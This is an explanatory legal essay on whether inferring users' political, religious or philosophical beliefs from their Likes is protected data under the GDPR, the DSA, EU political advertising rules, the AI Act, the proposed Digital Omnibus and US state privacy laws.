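Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) criticizes the Court for giving little guidance on when a visit to a website reveals something sensitive and for leaving national courts to decide. A later case, C-21/23 (2024), suggests that the threshold is low, because the Court treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data even though a customer might be buying medicine for someone else. Rijo reports that in November 2025 a German court applied similar reasoning to the contents of shopping carts.

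The closest real case to the example comes from Austria, where the postal company used an algorithm to guess people's party affinities from social and demographic facts. A man offended by the party assigned to him sued. Austrian courts treated the guess as data about his political opinions and ordered the company to stop. He also asked for €1,000 in damages, and in C-300/21 (2023) the CJEU held that he had to show actual harm, though not serious harm. The label "values tradition and authority" is one step further from a political opinion than the Austrian label, which named a party.

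### Where moral foundations fall

The GDPR does not define a philosophical belief. In *Campbell and Cosans v United Kingdom* (1982), a case about corporal punishment in schools, the European Court of Human Rights held that convictions need a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance. Pacifism clearly qualifies. A high score on the authority foundation is not enough, because someone who thinks children should respect their elders may have no worked-out doctrine and may never have put the thought into words. On its own, the label resembles a personality trait, and traits such as introversion are not on the Article 9 list.

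But the label may reveal a protected belief indirectly. "Values tradition and authority" is close to "conservative", and a political party that pays to reach people with this label is probably using it to find conservatives. A purity score is closer to religion, partly because one MFQ item is about God's approval. A high care score reveals much less, since most people of every party and faith say they care about suffering. The legal risk is therefore greatest for the binding foundations, which models also predict best.

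Whether a prediction reveals political opinions depends partly on its accuracy. Preniqi and colleagues' predictions of how much people value authority, based on their Likes for musicians, correlated with measured scores at 0.28. If valuing authority correlates with politics at 0.4, and the prediction is related to politics only through authority, the prediction correlates with politics at only 0.11. It would place about 54% of people in the correct half of the political spectrum, so it is hard to argue that the prediction reveals anyone's opinions. The correlation could be higher if the model detects politics directly.

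The British regulator's guidance has taken a middle position, treating an educated guess as special-category data only if the organisation uses it to treat someone differently. Under that test, the network would need consent because it uses the guess to sell advertising, at least if the label stands for politics or religion. A network that stored the same Likes without drawing the inference would not need consent. This distinction is sensible, but the guidance does not bind EU courts, and the CJEU does not consider a company's purpose, which points to a stricter rule.

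### When the label is wrong

The network might argue that such an inaccurate model cannot reveal anything. The 2023 ruling largely blocks this defence once the network has attached a belief to a person, because a false label of "Catholic" gets the same protection as a true one. The rule makes sense, since an employer who dislikes Catholics would treat someone with that label equally badly whether or not it was true. The defence is more plausible for the Likes themselves, before anyone has inferred anything from them.

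A wrong label may also breach the accuracy principle in Article 5, which requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct personal data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. When predicted and actual scores correlate at 0.28, sorting people into a high and a low half by predicted score puts about 41% of them in the wrong half. If the network applied the label "values tradition and authority" only to the tenth of users with the highest predicted scores, about 31% of them would still value authority less than the typical user.

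The network could reply that it recorded only a probability. European regulators' 2018 guidelines on profiling partly support this reply. In their example, a doctor's computer system places a patient in a group that is likely to get heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate even if he never gets it, because it recorded only that he was at higher risk. By the same reasoning, "59% likely to score above the median on authority" can be accurate for a woman who scores low, but the flat statement "values tradition and authority" would be inaccurate for her.

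The same guidelines warn that ordinary data can become sensitive through inference, and cite the 2013 study of Likes. They state that researchers correctly predicted the sexual orientation of 88% of men, which misinterprets the study's AUROC of 0.88, but the warning is still sound.

Recording the label as a probability therefore helps the network comply with the accuracy principle but not with Article 9. To correct the label, the woman would have to tell the network what she really believes, so she may prefer to have it deleted.

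### Advertisements, feeds and political messages

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, goes further than the GDPR on advertising. Article 26(3) bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling with special-category data, even if those people consent. The ban stops the network from using the label to target advertisements at the woman only if the label reveals a protected belief. It does not cover recommended posts. It may not cover a private chat assistant either, because the Act defines online platforms as services that distribute users' content to the public.

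Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. The woman could switch to that version to stop the label from shaping her feed, but the network would not have to delete the label or make that version the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram, and to keep it on once a user had chosen it.

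Political messages have a separate law, Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025. A campaign may use personal data to target online political advertising only under three conditions:

- the company that controls the data collected them from the person concerned;
- the person has explicitly consented to their use for political advertising, separately from any other consent;
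- the targeting involves no profiling with special-category data.

A party that wanted to reach people who value tradition and authority would probably fail the third condition, since it would be using the label as a sign of political sympathy. It might also fail the first, because the network produced the label from the woman's Likes and she didn't provide it herself.

The law's definition of political advertising includes messages designed to influence legislation. It would normally not cover the river-cleanup charity's request for donations, but it would cover a paid campaign for a stricter pollution law. Meta and Google responded to the law by withdrawing political advertising from their EU services in 2025, so the charity could not run such a campaign there even without targeting.

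### The ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if an AI system meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
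3. It leads someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban would almost certainly not cover an appeal to the woman about a sacred river. She might give £10 she would otherwise have kept, but this is not significant harm, and an argument based on her own values does not obviously impair her judgement. An AI system that found people with gambling problems and wore down their resistance with tailored messages is much more likely to fall under the ban. A related provision covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances, but a strong concern for authority is not such a vulnerability.

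The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Under the guidelines, using AI to personalise advertising is not inherently manipulative, but tailored messages that exploit personal data and cause significant harm are an example of manipulation. In most experiments, matching a message to its audience adds little to a good general message, so a regulator would struggle to prove that the matching had materially distorted anyone's behaviour.

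Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act prohibits using biometric data, such as facial images, to sort individuals by their inferred political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. The ban does not cover doing the same with music Likes. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a separate package of amendments, agreed in May 2026, which mainly simplifies how companies apply the Act.

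### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. An earlier draft had leaked, and the privacy group noyb's *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025) compares it with the existing law. The leaked draft would have settled the woman's case by limiting Article 9's protection of beliefs to data that "directly reveals" them. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that the draft would still have protected the statement "I am Muslim" but not a pattern of visits to political websites.

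The Commission deleted this change before publication (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*). Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, and White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that it would allow some use of sensitive data in AI training and biometric identity checks. The Council's earlier compromise text from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), leaves the Article 9 list unchanged and limits the AI exception to sensitive data that remain in a training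 set or model by accident, after the developer has taken steps to avoid them. The exception does not cover data from users' prompts or cases in which the company needs the sensitive data for its purpose, so a network that set out to label people's beliefs could not rely on it.

A change to the Article 6 rules may matter more. In *AI* (2026), noyb objects that the October text would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful as a legitimate interest, including data that people entered decades ago. The May version still let a person's interests override the company's, and Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the October position includes a right to object, so the permission may be less sweeping than noyb fears. Special-category data would still need an Article 9 exception, so the change would help the network only if the label counted as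 ordinary data. EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, had argued in February that the Commission's proposal would weaken the protection of inferred sensitive data, especially in large and opaque systems.

These proposed changes are not yet law. Members of the European Parliament presented a first draft report on 13 July, according to *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (Tar, 2026). MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes the draft as more protective than the Commission's version. The final text could be quite different, as members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. The campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS scores these in its *Data Privacy Ranking*, and counts 248 from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, that would weaken privacy and 24 that would strengthen it. Rudl reports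 that Parliament should agree its position in February 2027. The three institutions will then negotiate a final text, and the existing rules on inferred beliefs remain in force until they finish.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about twenty states have passed their own. Most of these laws list religious beliefs, but not political opinions, as sensitive. The table compares the EU with two states whose rules deal explicitly with inferences.

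| | Political opinions | Religious beliefs | Philosophical beliefs | Main duty for companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (GDPR) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Explicit consent, in practice |
| California | No | Yes | Yes | Let people limit the use of the data |
| Colorado | No | Yes | No | Consent |

California's definition of personal information includes inferences a business uses to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends or attitudes, which describes the woman's label almost exactly. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must disclose such inferences to a consumer on request, including those it generated itself. The woman could also ask the network to correct the label. She could limit its use as sensitive data only if it revealed a religious or philosophical belief. The network would not need her permission before using the label.

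Colorado's regulations define "sensitive data inferences" as inferences that a company uses to indicate a protected characteristic, such as religion. The network would need consent to use the label to find churchgoers, but probably not to find conservatives. Many state laws, including California's, exempt non-profits, so the river-cleanup charity could often make the same inference without these duties.

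The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices nationwide. In 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling characteristics derived from people's movements, including their religious views and political activities. Regulators who want broader rules must also consider the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down, on First Amendment grounds, a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing.

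Rules on chatbots mostly address dangers other than inferring users' values. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine when they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. It does not prohibit such inference. California's new regulations on automated decisions cover matters such as jobs, loans and housing, but exclude advertising. A narrower Utah law, passed in 2025, is more relevant. It bars providers of mental health chatbots from using what someone types to choose or customise advertisements for other products, but it does not cover general-purpose assistants.

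### Over-breadth and weak enforcement

Some lawyers think that the CJEU has made Article 9 too broad. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes the 2022 ruling as a very broad interpretation with significant consequences for companies. At its limit, this interpretation could cover a surname that suggests an ethnic origin, an order for halal meat, or nearly any long listening history. A streaming service might then need explicit consent to recommend gospel music based on what a user has played. If every service asked, people would probably agree without reading, and consent would protect them less.

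One reply is that courts can require a real link between the data and a belief. The 2023 ruling allows this, because its test is whether the data make it possible to reveal protected information. Another is that the law can focus on what companies do with the data. A company can recommend a choir to someone who likes choirs without concluding anything about her faith, but it does draw a conclusion about her outlook if it sells access to her as one of the "people who value tradition and authority." Limiting the law to direct statements would be simpler, but it would protect only people who state their religion openly, not those who keep it private.

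The opposite complaint is that the rules are strict but have little effect in practice. In June 2019 the British regulator found that the data exchanged in automated advertising auctions included fields for religion, politics and health, and that the industry's consent systems did not meet Article 9's requirements. Rijo reports that a classification with codes for "religion and spirituality" and depression was still widely used in 2026. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that rewriting the GDPR will achieve little unless its enforcement also changes.

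Enforcement sometimes works. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their LinkedIn groups, after campaigners complained that group membership could reveal protected beliefs and the European Commission asked the company for information. The netzpolitik.org page *Digitaler Omnibus* lists a 2026 report of a record fine for a Microsoft subsidiary over sensitive data from the dating app Grindr.

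Those cases concerned data that outsiders could identify. Implicit profiles are harder to police because they contain no labels for an inspector to find. But regulators can test what a system does. For example, they could create accounts that differ only in their music Likes and check whether the ones that follow gospel choirs see more advertisements from churches or conservative causes.
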